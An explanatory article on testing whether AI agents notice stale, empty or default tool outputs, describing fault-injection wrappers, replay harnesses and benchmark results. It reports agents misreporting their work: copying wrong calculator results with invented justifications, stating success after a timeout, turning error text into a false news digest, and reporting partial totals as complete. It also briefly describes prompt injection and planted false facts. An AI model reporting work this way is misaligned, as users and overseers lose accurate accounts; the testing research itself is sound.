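# Testing whether AI agents notice stale, empty or default data from their tools

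## Tool outputs that are wrong but look right

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It calls tools, such as a database query or a program that places orders, reads what they return, and continues until it gives an answer or completes an action. Almost everything an agent learns about the current state of the world comes through these tools. When a tool returns an error message, the agent can react to it. But a tool can also return a well-formed, believable answer that is wrong, such as last month's price, an empty list where records exist, or a zero that stands for "unknown". Ordinary software has always had this problem, but agents make it worse because a language model can turn a bad value into a confident sentence or a purchase before any person has looked at it. Researchers therefore deliberately give agents wrong outputs and observe whether they notice. Most of that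 work dates from 2026.

### How an agent calls a tool

Suppose a shop uses an agent to order another case of coffee filters whenever fewer than 20 boxes remain. The model cannot see the stockroom or run a program, so it relies on tools. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a documentation page for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the process. The developer supplies a list of tools, each with a schema, which is a machine-readable statement of the fields a request or response has and the types and values they may take. To find the stock level, the model writes a structured request containing the tool's name (`get_stock`, say) and its arguments (here, the product code). The harness, which is the ordinary code around the model, carries out the request by querying the stock database and passes the result back into the conversation. The model reads the result and either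 requests another tool or finishes.

On a normal day the stock lookup returns something like this:

```json
{"sku": "CF-100", "on_hand": 12, "counted_on": "2026-12-04"}
```

Twelve is less than 20, so the model requests a second tool, `place_order`, and the harness sends the order to the supplier. The model never sees the database or the code that queried it. It sees only the schema, the result and the rest of the conversation, so any reason to doubt the number 12 has to come from those.

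The harness can also mark a result as a failure. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* gives the example of a weather service that is down. The harness returns the text of the connection error with a field called `is_error` set to true, and the model tells the user about the failure. According to the same page, a result may also have no content and no error flag. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools, defines a similar flag in *Tools* (2026), part of its specification. It also lets developers publish a schema for a tool's output and says the receiving software should check results against it. In its example, a weather tool must return a temperature, a humidity figure and a description of conditions. Checking against this schema would catch a missing humidity figure but not out-of-date weather, because old readings have the same format as current ones.

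### Silent errors and their neighbours

A silent error is a tool result that is wrong for the task but well formed, believable and free of any error signal. Some papers call it a "silent failure" or an "implicit failure". *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents in online commerce, defines it in nearly the same way, and adds that the result must differ from the correct one in a meaning that matters to the task. In its example, a tool labels the interests of a user who mostly watches local football videos, one of which mentions blockchain-based fan tokens. While developers were building the agent, the tool returned "local sports". A later update gave too much weight to the word "blockchain", and the tool began to return "blockchain" instead. Both labels are allowed, so nothing signals a failure. Zhang and colleagues trace such errors to changes in the data, the tool's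 code or the deployed version after developers have built the agent.

Whether a result counts as an error depends on the task. If `get_stock` returns 11 when 12 boxes remain, the agent still reorders. If it returns 41, the agent does nothing and the shop runs out. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) expresses this as a threshold. Let *o* be the tool's output, *o\** the correct output and *d* the distance between them. The error matters when *d*(*o*, *o\**) > ε, where ε is the deviation beyond which the final answer scores worse than it would have with the correct output. The threshold is easy to state for the coffee filters, where any wrong count on the same side of 20 as the true one is harmless, but few tasks have such a clear threshold.

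Unlike a silent error, an explicit error comes with a signal, such as a timeout, an error message or `is_error` set to true. An error that is explicit at one point in a system can become silent at the next if the code in between doesn't pass the signal on.

Models also state false things without being misled by a tool. Fabrication means stating as fact a value that is wrong or that no tool output supports. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, reported that an investor's shopping agent bought 72 eggs that were not on the shopping list, and that the agent could not explain the purchase. A bad tool result can also lead a model to fabricate. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) tests for this with 1,024 questions about fictional internal systems. The model can answer each question only by calling a tool, and the tool call fails. If a tool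 returns no balance and the agent states one anyway, the tool is at fault for the missing balance and the model for the stated one.

A working tool can also return accurate data for the wrong request, as when an agent mistakenly sends the product code for tea filters and receives a correct count of tea filters. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) give a real example in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*. They asked an agent for clinical trials with "FDAAA 801 Violations", a reference to a US law on trial reporting. The agent searched for the whole phrase, but the database expected only "FDAAA 801", so the search returned nothing. They count this as a silent failure because neither the agent nor the user learns that anything went wrong. For testing, it still matters whether the request or the tool was at fault, because fixing this failure requires a better query, not a repair to the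 tool.

Malicious text is usually studied separately as prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or tool result in the hope that the agent will obey them. *AgentCheck* (2026), a workbench for injecting faults into agents, separates execution, data-quality and security faults. Execution faults include timeouts and refused access. Data-quality faults return no error code and consist of outdated values, conflicting values from two tools, answers to a different question, and empty results. The security group covers planted instructions and also planted false facts, which look just like silent errors to the agent. Unlike a silent error, a planted fact comes from an adversary, who can choose the falsehood most likely to deceive the agent.

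### Stale, empty and default

A stale value was true once. Suppose 12 boxes remain, but the tool reads from a copy of the database that dates from early November:

```json
{"sku": "CF-100", "on_hand": 41}
```

The agent leaves the order for another day. Nothing in the result shows how old it is, whereas the earlier example had a `counted_on` field that the agent could have compared with today's date.

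An empty result contains nothing: a list without entries, a blank string, a null.

```json
{"sku": "CF-100", "locations": []}
```

A tool may return an empty list because there is nothing to find, as when no warehouse stocks coffee filters. It may also do so because the account lacks permission to see the warehouse, or because the tool caught an error and returned an empty list in its place. Some public interfaces return zero rows for a query they have parsed incorrectly. The empty list looks the same in every case. Singh and colleagues found an example in the software that connects agents to ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register of clinical trials. For a trial without published results, the software returned a success status and an empty list of outcomes, where the website displays "No Results Posted".

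A default is a placeholder that stands in for a missing value.

```json
{"sku": "CF-100", "on_hand": 0, "counted_on": "1970-01-01"}
```

Many computers measure time in seconds from 1 January 1970, so a missing date stored as zero becomes that day. Both the date and the stock count of 0 should make the agent suspicious here. Without the date, though, the agent would accept the 0, since shops do run out of things, and order filters that the shop may not need. A default like this is harder to spot than a null, which shows that a value is missing, because zero is also a valid stock count.

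The categories of stale, empty and default data can overlap. For example, an old, empty list that a tool keeps serving is both stale and empty. The categories also don't cover every silent error. A tool can return fresh, complete data that doesn't match the request, as when a public interface ignores a search filter and returns everything.

### Silent errors in working systems

Stale, empty and default data all occur in tools outside the laboratory. For *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026), Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues read bug reports from MCP servers, the programs that expose tools to agents, and confirmed 833 discussions of faults that appear while the server runs. One server accepted paths with hyphens but "silently returned empty results" for paths with underscores, although matching content existed. Another kept showing outdated content because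 an update never reached the published result. Other faults include tools that report success after an underlying failure, and servers that accept settings but ignore them and use the defaults. The researchers also invited about 1,200 developers to a survey, and the 55 who completed it had met, on average, 20 of the 27 subcategories of fault. The study shows that these faults occur but doesn't measure how often, because it covers obvious faults as well as silent ones and draws on the repositories with the most bug reports. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a test suite for tool-using agents, lists a tool that succeeds but returns an old snapshot among its planned additions.

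Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, followed a single system closely. It is a personal assistant that has run continuously since March 2026, with about 40 scheduled jobs and models from eight providers. Between 9 April and 2 June, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system was failing while every automatic indicator stayed green. The silence lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. Wu sorts the incidents by the way each error escaped notice:

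| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Environment and platform quirks | 1 | A command missing on macOS made a protective wrapper report tools as unavailable |
| Design-assumption mismatches | 4 | A parser relied on line positions, so one omitted line shifted every later field |
| Error swallowing and dilution | 5 | A used-up quota reached the operator only as "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
| Chained hallucination and fabrication | 4 | Error messages became a false news analysis |
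| Operational omission and forensic blind spots | 8 | A finished daily job never ran, because nobody had put it on the schedule |

The false news analysis began when one malformed character caused a request to fail with an explicit error. A logging function wrote the error text into the channel that carried data, and a later step passed it to a language model to summarize. The model wrote about a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system delivered this to the user as a routine digest. The 60-day incident, a failing backup, shows that an empty result can be misread. The operating system was blocking both the backup and the diagnostic programs, so the programs returned nothing, and the diagnosis recorded this as "normal/empty".

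A person reading the system's output caught roughly 70% of the failures. The 4,286 unit tests caught almost none, though Wu notes that this is partly because a failure caught by a test never becomes a silent incident. A separate review of the first 15 incidents is less open to this objection. The audit rules in place beforehand would have fully caught none of them, while rules Wu added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13. These results come from one system with an unusually attentive owner, and Wu and an AI assistant classified the incidents with no independent check. Wu's definition of silent failure is also broader than wrong tool output, covering any error whose signal never reaches a person in usable form.

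Singh and colleagues audited ToolUniverse, a platform that connects agents to scientific databases and software. They count a failure as silent when the call appears to succeed, the information is insufficient for the task, and nobody tells the agent or the user. They sampled 63 databases and other resources. For each, a language model compared the documentation, the programming interface (API), the release notes and the bug reports, and proposed places where information might go missing. They then had an agent run queries aimed at each suspected gap, and repeated the queries with different inputs. Two authors manually reviewed the 198 test cases for 15 of the resources.

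Researchers confirmed 91 failures, of which 52 arose in the APIs and 25 in the wrappers, the thin layers of code that adapt an API for an agent. The most common problem was missing data or fields (38 occurrences), followed by trouble with searching, filtering and ranking (20). For one metabolic model, an API returned null for the organism, although the database's own search results showed it. A search tool for a database of more than 61,000 structures returned at most 1,000 records. The researchers add that the agent usually reported obvious failures, such as a refused login, but often did not mention that a result might be cut short.

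Each test case targeted a gap that the researchers already suspected, so the 91 out of 198 result can't be used to estimate how often scientific tools fail. The paper is also inconsistent about how the 15 resources were chosen, describing the selection as random in one place and as based on documented candidate failures in another. The audit does establish that more than four-fifths of the confirmed losses arose in the API or the wrapper, before the agent had read anything.

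### The broken calculator

Research on whether models notice such errors goes back to the 2024 experiments by Sun and colleagues. They argued that most earlier work on recovery from tool failures had assumed that a correct request gets a correct answer and that errors come with a message. They dropped both assumptions and tested models with a calculator, a tool whose answers a model could check for itself.

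One study tested five models on 300 arithmetic problems, each with three whole numbers and two operations, such as 9 × (20 + 7). Each prompt contained the problem and what looked like a calculator's output, and asked the model for the answer. In the broken condition, the output had a changed digit, a shifted magnitude or a flipped sign, so a true result of 25 might appear as 21, 205 or −25. The study then repeated the test with two additions to the prompt. One was a short warning that the tool can be wrong, with a request to verify its output. The other was a checklist of four questions, which asked whether the sign, the magnitude, the last digit and all the digits were right. The study measured the percentage of correct answers.

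| Model | Best without a tool | Correct calculator | Broken calculator | Broken, with warning | Broken, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85 | 99 | 23 | 53 | 46 |
| GPT-4 | 90 | 98 | 76 | 82 | 85 |
| Command-R | 63 | 86 | 16 | 14 | 14 |
| Command-R+ | 77 | 94 | 57 | 76 | 81 |
| Gemini-1.5 | 90 | 98 | 84 | 90 | 87 |

Every model did worse with a broken calculator than with none. GPT-3.5 solved 85% of the problems unaided but only 23% when the prompt contained a wrong result. The models tended to copy the wrong number and invent a justification for it. Warnings helped four of the five models, by 6 to 30 percentage points, and had no effect on Command-R. The checklist had no clear advantage over the one-line warning, which is a little surprising, since Sun and colleagues wrote its questions to match the errors they planted. They also tried giving the model a confidence score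 for the calculator's output, with similarly mixed results. They computed that score from the difference between the true and the altered answer, which no real calculator could supply.

In a second test, the models only had to accept or reject the calculator's output, and 300 correct results were mixed in with the 300 altered ones. GPT-3.5 judged 79% of them correctly and GPT-4 92%, where guessing would give 50%. So the models could often recognise a wrong result that they would still have copied into an answer. Warnings made the smaller models more likely to reject any output, including correct ones. The models were better at spotting altered answers that looked different from the correct one as text than those that were far off in value, and their rejection rate dropped sharply for answers above a million.

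Sun and colleagues then studied errors that arise naturally in ALFRED, a simulated household in which a robot follows instructions. Two models that can read images, GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro, judged the outputs of two components, one that names the objects in view and one that proposes the robot's next action. The researchers scored the models with F1, a 0-to-100 measure that falls when a model misses cases or flags too many. For the action component, a checklist of common failures raised Gemini's score from 49 to 63. For the object component, no form of help changed the scores much, and the best stayed in the 60s. The models often rejected outputs whose mistakes didn't affect the task, such as a misnamed object that the robot did not need. They detected that *o* differed from *o\** but had trouble judging whether the difference exceeded the threshold ε described above.

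The calculator's errors were easier to catch, because a model can redo a sum it doubts but can't check a stockroom count by reasoning alone. The five models tested are also long out of date, but the gap between loud and quiet failures remains. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested six models and found that agents recognised that something was wrong in 91.3% of trials where the tool announced an error, but in only 58.8% of trials where it returned a well-formed wrong value.

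## How a test replaces a true output with a false one

To test whether an agent notices wrong results, researchers deliberately cause a chosen failure under controlled conditions, a method called fault injection. Waiting for a tool to fail on its own could take a long time, and the tester might never learn what the correct result would have been. Fault injection is older than AI agents. Netflix, for example, became known for deliberately disrupting its own running services to check that they recovered. Agents are easy to test this way because every tool result passes through the harness, where testers can change it before it reaches the model.

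### Between the agent and the tool

Suppose a delivery has brought the shop's stock of coffee filters to 26 boxes, 8 in the shop and 18 in the warehouse. The agent calls `get_stock`, and the true result is:

```json
{"sku": "CF-100", "counted_on": "2026-12-05",
 "locations": [{"site": "shop", "on_hand": 8},
               {"site": "warehouse", "on_hand": 18}]}
```

The agent orders only when fewer than 20 boxes remain, so it should do nothing. In a test, a small piece of code called a wrapper sits between the harness and the tool:

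1. The wrapper receives the agent's request and decides whether to corrupt this call.
2. It forwards the request to the real tool and gets the true result back.
3. If it has picked this call, it changes the result, for example by lowering the warehouse figure from 18 to 4.
4. It writes the request, the true result and the altered result to a log.
5. It hands the altered result to the harness, which adds it to the conversation as usual.

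The model now reads a total of 12. If it trusts that figure, it orders filters the shop doesn't need. For a timeout or an error message, the wrapper could skip the second step, since it can generate either one without the tool. A silent error is easier to build from the true result, which already has the right fields and realistic values.

*ChaosLLM* (Iannillo, 2025) describes an early wrapper of this kind. It intercepts the agent only where its chosen action becomes a tool call, so the tester doesn't have to edit the agent's prompts, memory, control loop or tools.

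The wrapper can also change the request before it reaches the tool. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), researchers intercepted the model's first tool call in a task and replaced one argument with another valid one, such as changing London to Manchester or moving a date by 180 days. The tool then worked correctly and returned a true answer to a question the agent had not asked. The tester does not have to invent a believable result, because the tool supplies one. The log has to keep both versions of the request, or a reader would think the model had asked about Manchester.

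Some fault injectors for agents alter the language model's replies rather than the tools' outputs. AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*, the web page of a testing toolkit, describes a system that intercepts the traffic between an agent and its language model. It can, for example, cut the model's reply to 30% of its length. This tests how the surrounding software copes with a faulty model, not whether the agent notices bad data from its tools.

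### Leaving the database alone

The wrapper changes only the message to the agent. The stock database still contains 26, so an agent that doubts the figure can find the correct one. In an example from *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), an agent has to find the top-earning store, and its tool attributes a plausible sum to the wrong store. The source table is still correct, so an agent that reads it can correct the mistake. If the tester had also changed the table, every tool would have returned the false figure and checking would not have helped.

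An intact database also lets the tester score agents against it. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) scores agents on the state they leave behind. For a travel booking, a program checks that the right flight is confirmed for the right passenger, whatever the agent wrote along the way. Before the experiment starts, the software behind *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* checks on every task that a corruption changes the returned value but not the environment's state. When the corrupted call writes data, as a purchase does, the call goes through normally and only the confirmation is false.

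Scoring by final state can miss failures, though. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, runs with a corrupted value ended in the same state as a clean run of the same model 60.4% of the time, nearly as often as two clean runs did (63.3%). Yet the agent hadn't treated the wrong value as a problem in about four runs out of ten. If the agent only reads a value, a wrong one can make its report to the user false without changing the database. Tasks that end in an answer therefore need a check on the answer too.

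Even if the database holds the true value, the agent may not see it. *SSCBench* (2026), a study of what fault-injection tests can prove, points out that later tool calls may contradict the false value before it does damage, only afterward, or never. Two runs can therefore contain the same fault and end the same way even though only one of the agents had a chance to discover it.

### Replaying a run with one response changed

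If a tester ran the agent once with true results and once with a false one, many of the differences between the runs would be due to chance rather than the false result. A live tool may return something new the second time, and the model doesn't always make the same choices. That is why two clean runs in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* so often ended in different states.

One remedy is to hold the tool results fixed. In *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026), which uses customer-service tasks from a retail benchmark, each corrupted case differs from its clean case in exactly one tool return. *AgentCheck*, the workbench introduced earlier, does the same for a developer's own agent by recording a clean run and replaying it. In plain pseudocode:

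```
CLEAN RUN
  run the agent on the task with its real tools
  save each response under (tool, arguments, call number)

FAULTED RUN
  run the agent on the same task again
  for each tool call:
      if a saved response matches the call, use it
      otherwise send the call to the real tool
      if this is the chosen call, corrupt the response
      give the response to the agent
  failed_checks = the checks that this run fails

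RUN WITH A FIX
  add the proposed fix to the agent
  repeat the faulted run: same call, same corruption
  fix_confirmed = every check in failed_checks now passes
```

In one scenario, a user asks for the most recent population figure for India. In the clean run, the tool returns about 1.43 billion, dated 2024. In the other run, the injector replaces this with the 2011 census figure of about 1.21 billion and leaves the response's year field showing 2011. Both runs receive identical results up to that call, so the corrupted response is the only difference in the tools' behavior.

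The agent may then make a tool call it didn't make in the clean run, such as a search for a newer estimate. AgentCheck has no saved response for that call, so it sends the call to the real tool. Otherwise the agent couldn't investigate its doubts, and the test would only show how it behaves without any. However, live results can change from day to day, so the test is less controlled after the runs diverge.

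Developers use the third run to test a fix. In another scenario, the injector caused a timeout in a tool that validates the timing of scheduled jobs, and the agent reported success without receiving a verdict. The developer added a wrapper that repeats a call after a timeout. When AgentCheck injected the same timeout, the wrapper called the tool again and received the true verdict. The second call worked because the rule corrupts only one call, identified by its tool and number.

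A `fix_confirmed` verdict covers only one fault in one scenario, and the algorithm checks only what failed before the fix, so a fix that broke something else could still pass. Replay doesn't remove the model's own randomness, but the AgentCheck team reduced it by setting the models to choose their most likely output. When they repeated 36 scenarios with the same saved responses, the pass and fail results were identical. Because the clean run and any diverging calls use real tools, the team advises connecting only tools that are read-only or run in a sandbox, an isolated copy where mistakes do no harm.

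### Six false versions of one true result

A wrapper can corrupt the stock result in many ways. These six cover most of what researchers inject:

| Version | What changes | Total the agent sees | What makes it believable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale | `"counted_on": "2026-12-04"`, warehouse `"on_hand": 4` | 12 | The whole record was correct yesterday |
| Empty | `"locations": []` | 0 | The tool would return the same for a product that no site stocks |
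| Default-filled | warehouse `"on_hand": 0` | 8 | Zero is a valid count, and the shop's own figure is right |
| Truncated | the warehouse entry disappears | 8 | The list is well formed, and no field gives the number of sites |
| Missing field | `{"site": "warehouse"}` with no `on_hand` | 8, if the agent skips the gap | Some systems leave out a field when they have nothing to report |
| Wrong entity | `"sku": "CF-110"`, with 3 and 4 boxes | 7 | The figures are real and current, but belong to another size of filter |

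All six totals are deliberately below 20, so an agent that accepts any of them places an unnecessary order. A change from 26 to 24 would fall below the threshold ε described earlier and test nothing.

Some of the six versions are easier to detect than others. The missing field is the easiest, since checking the result against a schema that requires `on_hand` would catch it. Comparing the product code in the result with the one in the request would catch the wrong-entity version, as long as the tester leaves the code in. If the tester rewrites the code to CF-100, nothing in the result would look odd. With the stale version, the tester similarly chooses whether to leave the date in. AgentCheck left the year on the Indian census figure; deleting it would have removed any visible sign of the figure's age. Zhang and colleagues list stale values among seven kinds of silent error but leave them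 out of their benchmark, because an agent could recognise one only from earlier or dated evidence that it doesn't have.

Their other six kinds are mostly refinements of "wrong entity" and "wrong value". They include a neighbouring category, a category that is too broad or too narrow, a near-duplicate of the right item, a number moved into the next valid range, and a phrase that looks similar but has a different business meaning. Each substitute is either a compatible value from another case or the true value transformed by a fixed rule. Simpler rules are also common. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* changed a number by 20 to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field.

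The size of the change matters a lot. Iannillo tested three OpenAI models on five simple tasks, such as splitting a restaurant bill, and corrupted the tool's output either slightly, by adding a random offset to a number or changing a single character, or heavily, by scrambling it into something obviously wrong. The agents gave a wrong answer in 24 of 45 runs after the small change, but in only 7 of 45 after the scrambling, when they usually ignored the tool and worked the problem out themselves. The tasks are tiny and the models old, but a test that injects only obviously wrong outputs will make an agent look more careful than it is.

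Truncating a tool's output can mislead an agent as much as inventing a number. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) describes a run in which a read returned half the rows of a sales table, all of them correct. The agent added them up and reported total revenue "across all rows" of $32,000, when the true total was $48,750.

### Faults modelled on bug reports

A tester also has to decide how often each of the six versions should occur. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) takes the proportions from bug reports. The paper's tool, MCP-Injector, works with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the open standard through which agents call tools on servers. Because MCP gives calls and results a standard format, an injector can sit between the agent and the real server, acting as a server to the agent and as a client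 to the real server. It works with any agent that uses the protocol.

Each call goes through four stages. The injector observes the call by reading the tool's name, the arguments and the context. It decides whether to inject a fault and which one, using a list of faults with weights, the state of any fault already under way and a stream of random numbers that the tester can reproduce. It acts by forwarding the call, altering the response, or withholding one. Finally it records what it did. It has one operator that changes nothing and six that cause faults:

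| Operator | Effect on the agent | Share of the fault mix |
|---|---|---|
| OP0, null injector | The true result arrives unchanged | none (control) |
| OP1, minor mistake | About 8% of words have one character changed | 1.4% |
| OP2, incorrect output | About 35% of words become random values of the same type | 13.7% |
| OP3, invalid output | The result has the wrong type, such as a number for text | 4.0% |
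| OP4, explicit error | An error message arrives | 71.2% |
| OP5, delayed response | The result arrives 30 seconds late | 1.5% |
| OP6, silent drop | No response ever arrives | 8.2% |

OP0 checks whether the injector's presence alone makes agents do worse, which would make the later results suspect. Iannillo and colleagues compared scores with and without the injector in 18 tests and found no significant difference after correcting for the number of tests, though they couldn't rule out a slight effect in one configuration.

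To set the shares, they collected 57,240 discussions from 1,774 public repositories of MCP servers and had a language model classify each by type of failure and duration. Two researchers checked a sample of 117 and agreed closely. The shares reflect what people report rather than how often tools fail, and people are more likely to report a failure they can reproduce. Silent errors are probably under-reported too, since someone has to notice them first. The operators are cruder than the six versions in the table. None truncates a list or drops a field, and replacing a third of the words at random makes an output much less believable than yesterday's stock count.

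The experiment tested two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, in three agent frameworks. Each combination of model and framework attempted 25 tasks three times under each of three conditions (no injector, OP0 and the fault mix), for 1,350 runs. A language model graded the results. The average task score fell from 8.08 out of 10 with OP0 to 3.23 with faults. The larger model kept no greater share of its fault-free score than the smaller one. Under faults, it completed 91.1% of tasks and the smaller one completed 95.6%, though that difference could be chance.

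Iannillo and colleagues conclude that larger models aren't more fault-tolerant, but the evidence for this is limited. The two models scored almost the same without faults (8.37 and 8.13), so the larger one had little advantage on these tasks to carry over to the runs with faults. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit from size. And since over 70% of the fault mix consisted of announced errors, the result is weak evidence about silent ones.

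Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, found a small benefit from model size over a wider range of sizes. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, puts agents through multi-step tasks in which some tools have working substitutes. Across six models with downloadable weights, task success without faults rose 17.85 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size, while the rate of recovery from faults rose only 4.88 points, a 3.66-fold difference. The six models come from several developers and differ in much besides size, so the exact ratio deserves little weight.

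### Which call to corrupt

Specifying a fault by tool and call number is simple, but agents choose their own steps and may never make that call. Kaynar and colleagues aimed each fault at a named tool and, optionally, at text in its arguments. In 118 of their 2,100 runs, the agent never made a matching call. In another 84 of the 307 runs where the injector tried to shorten a result, nothing changed, often because the result had only one row or was already an error. Injectors need a log partly because, without one, an agent that never encountered the fault would look as if it had handled it.

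There is no perfect way to treat runs in which the fault never fires. Kaynar and colleagues kept them in their results, which dilutes the measured effect of the faults. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* dropped them, 226 in all. That removes the dilution, but in the remaining runs the agent's own choices led it to the fault, and those agents may not be typical. Faults that needed a particular tool failed to fire most often. A missing tool took effect in 71% of its runs, whereas a corrupted value, which could affect almost any call, took effect in 97%.

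Zhu and colleagues reduce the problem by attaching the fault to a group of interchangeable tools. Whichever tool the agent picks first becomes the faulty one and the others keep working, so the agent can't avoid the fault by luck but still has another tool to use. They also write the false response in advance for each task, so every model receives the same one. Zhang and colleagues go further and start every agent from the same recorded history, with the wrong value already in it.

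The timing of a false output also matters, because an early error has more steps in which to spread but also more later results that might contradict it. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* aimed to inject faults in the middle of a task, which the injector estimated from the number of user messages. Agents often make several calls per message, so the faults arrived early, at a median of step 3, while the reference solutions had a median of 7 calls.

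### Faults that clear and faults that stay

A transient fault clears before the agent repeats the call, while a persistent fault returns the same wrong output again. This mostly affects whether retrying is enough when the error is explicit, but for a silent error it also affects whether retrying can expose the error. If a transient fault produced the false total of 12, a second call to `get_stock` returns 26, and the agent can see that the two figures can't both be right. If the fault is persistent, the second call returns 12 again, which looks like confirmation, and the agent needs another source, such as the delivery records, to find the error.

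Tests differ in how long their faults last. Iannillo's early experiments had only persistent faults. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, each fault occurs once and later calls work normally, so the agent can always recover. ToolMaze tests persistent and temporary faults, each with explicit and silent errors, making four conditions. Kaynar and colleagues vary the duration by cause. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases have a 50% chance of clearing at each retry, but truncated and malformed results come back damaged every time. That seems realistic for silent errors, since a server that misreads a query once will usually misread it again. AgentChaos adds intermittent faults, which affect each call with a probability of 30%, and bursts, in which the first three calls fail and the rest succeed.

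In the bug reports behind MCP-Injector, 91.3% of the failures were permanent. The share was even higher in the experiment, where transient and intermittent faults made up only 9 of the 1,905 faults that fired. A permanent fault, once selected, corrupts every later call, while the agents typically made only two calls, too few for the rarer kinds to show up. The agents' behaviour shifted the mix further. Runs with incorrect output averaged 7.5 faults each, against 4.2 for runs with error messages. Iannillo and colleagues suggest that the agents kept calling the tool because the perturbed outputs came back as successes.

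### One fault or a rate per call

Injecting one fault per run makes the cause of a failure easy to identify. The alternative is to give every call a chance of failing, which is closer to how an unreliable service behaves. If each call fails independently with probability *p*, a task with *n* calls meets at least one fault with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each call has a 10% chance of a fault, a ten-call task has about a 65% chance of at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). About 26% of ten-call tasks have two or more, which makes it hard to tell which fault caused a failure. With twenty calls, the chance of at least one fault rises to 88%.

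Gupta injects faults into 5 to 10% of calls in a light setting, 15 to 20% in a medium one and 25 to 30% in a heavy one. Before each call, a wrapper around the tools draws a random number to decide whether to inject a fault and which kind. For a fault that a retry can fix, it returns an error message without running the tool. For other faults, it runs the tool and alters the response. The faults include timeouts, rate limits, partial responses, changed schemas, stale data and empty results.

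When a test injects faults at a set rate, agents that make more calls meet more faults. In the MCP-Injector experiment, one framework met 8.6 faults per run on average and the other two met 2.3 and 1.8, so differences in their scores partly reflect how often they call tools. An agent that calls a tool twice to check a result would also meet more faults than a careless agent that calls it once.

Injecting errors at a per-call rate suits training better than diagnosis. *Agent-Reflex* (2026), which trains agents to recover from failures, logged 177,700 tool returns from nine public benchmarks, sorted the 24,510 errors among them into eight families, and injected these at random. Unlike Iannillo and colleagues, the researchers balanced the families so that agents would meet rare failures often enough to learn from them. Logs are a good source of realistic timeouts and refusals, but sorting the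 error returns won't find silent errors, because they look like successes in a log.

AgentCheck injects one fault at a time, and its makers haven't tested how agents cope with several together, such as a stale count followed by an empty list of deliveries.

### Simulated tools and real ones

ToolMaze has 270 simulated tools, modelled by hand on real ones, that always give the same answer to the same request. Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, also use local, predictable tools to compare ways of recovering from failures. They run every method on the same tasks with the same schedule of faults, so a difference in results comes from the method. They acknowledge that this is not a full test against live services. Kaynar and colleagues combine real files and databases with an injector that adds most of the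 faults.

Real services are harder to work with because they change or go down. The benchmark ToolBench calls thousands of public interfaces, and its results shift when this happens. Its successor, StableToolBench, therefore stores earlier responses and has a language model imitate the interfaces when no stored response exists.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *SilentProbe* that this solution removes the failures that testers should worry about. A simulator that follows the documentation won't reproduce a server silently ignoring part of a request, because no documentation describes that behaviour. They found silent failures in a commercial service for searching people by job and employer. A search for the seniority level `vp` with a range of company sizes found 28,417 people. The same search with `vice_president` found none and gave no error, because the service didn't recognise the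 term. When they wrote the range as `51-200` instead of `51,200`, the service dropped the filter but reported success, returning 160,884 people, exactly as many as with no range.

Ignoring a filter and returning a long list of real people is more dangerous than returning an empty list, because an agent has less reason to doubt the long one. The usual catalogues of tool faults also omit this error. Li and colleagues note that AgentNoiseBench, a benchmark that uses a language model to invent faulty responses, sorts them into five categories, and none covers an ignored filter.

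Their objection is strongest against simulators built from documentation. They extend it to MirrorAPI, which was trained on recorded requests and responses to imitate more than 7,000 interfaces. Such a simulator might reproduce an ignored filter if the recordings included one, but testers couldn't rely on that. The objection matters less for fault injection, where the tester chooses the fault. Once someone has seen a real service ignore a filter, a wrapper can reproduce the fault by deleting the filter from the agent's request before forwarding it, so that the tool returns unfiltered results.

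## When a missed error counts against the agent

A missed error counts against an agent only if the agent could see or look up something that contradicted the false output. Suppose a wrapper lowers the shop's count of coffee filters from 26 boxes to 12, and the agent orders more. If the agent had no way to find out that 12 was wrong, recording a failure would be unfair, because a careful shop manager with the same information would also have ordered more.

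### Where the contradiction can be

A missed error is easiest to judge when the tool's response contains the contradiction. In the India population test from *AgentCheck*, the tool returned an outdated census figure along with its year, 2011. Three of the five agent configurations presented that figure as current, while the other two gave the 2024 one. All five could see the year, so the three wrong answers are the agents' fault.

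A tool result can also contradict something the agent read earlier. In one run from RITE, the e-commerce benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, the task gave a live stream's start and end times, and the corrupted tool result shifted both by 140 seconds. The agent could have caught the error by comparing the result with the task.

In other cases the agent needs one more call to find the error. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) built a catalogue service that can ignore one condition of a search and return the wrong count. The reply is a single number, so rereading it doesn't help, but extra queries to the same service return counts that don't add up. For the coffee filters, checking the delivery records could expose the error.

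Sometimes nothing the agent can see contradicts the bad data. Say the stock tool keeps returning the old, undated count of 41 and is the agent's only source. An agent could avoid the mistake only by distrusting every count, including the correct ones, so the result isn't evidence about how careful the agent is. Testers may still want to run this case, since it measures how much damage the tool can do and may persuade its developers to add a date.

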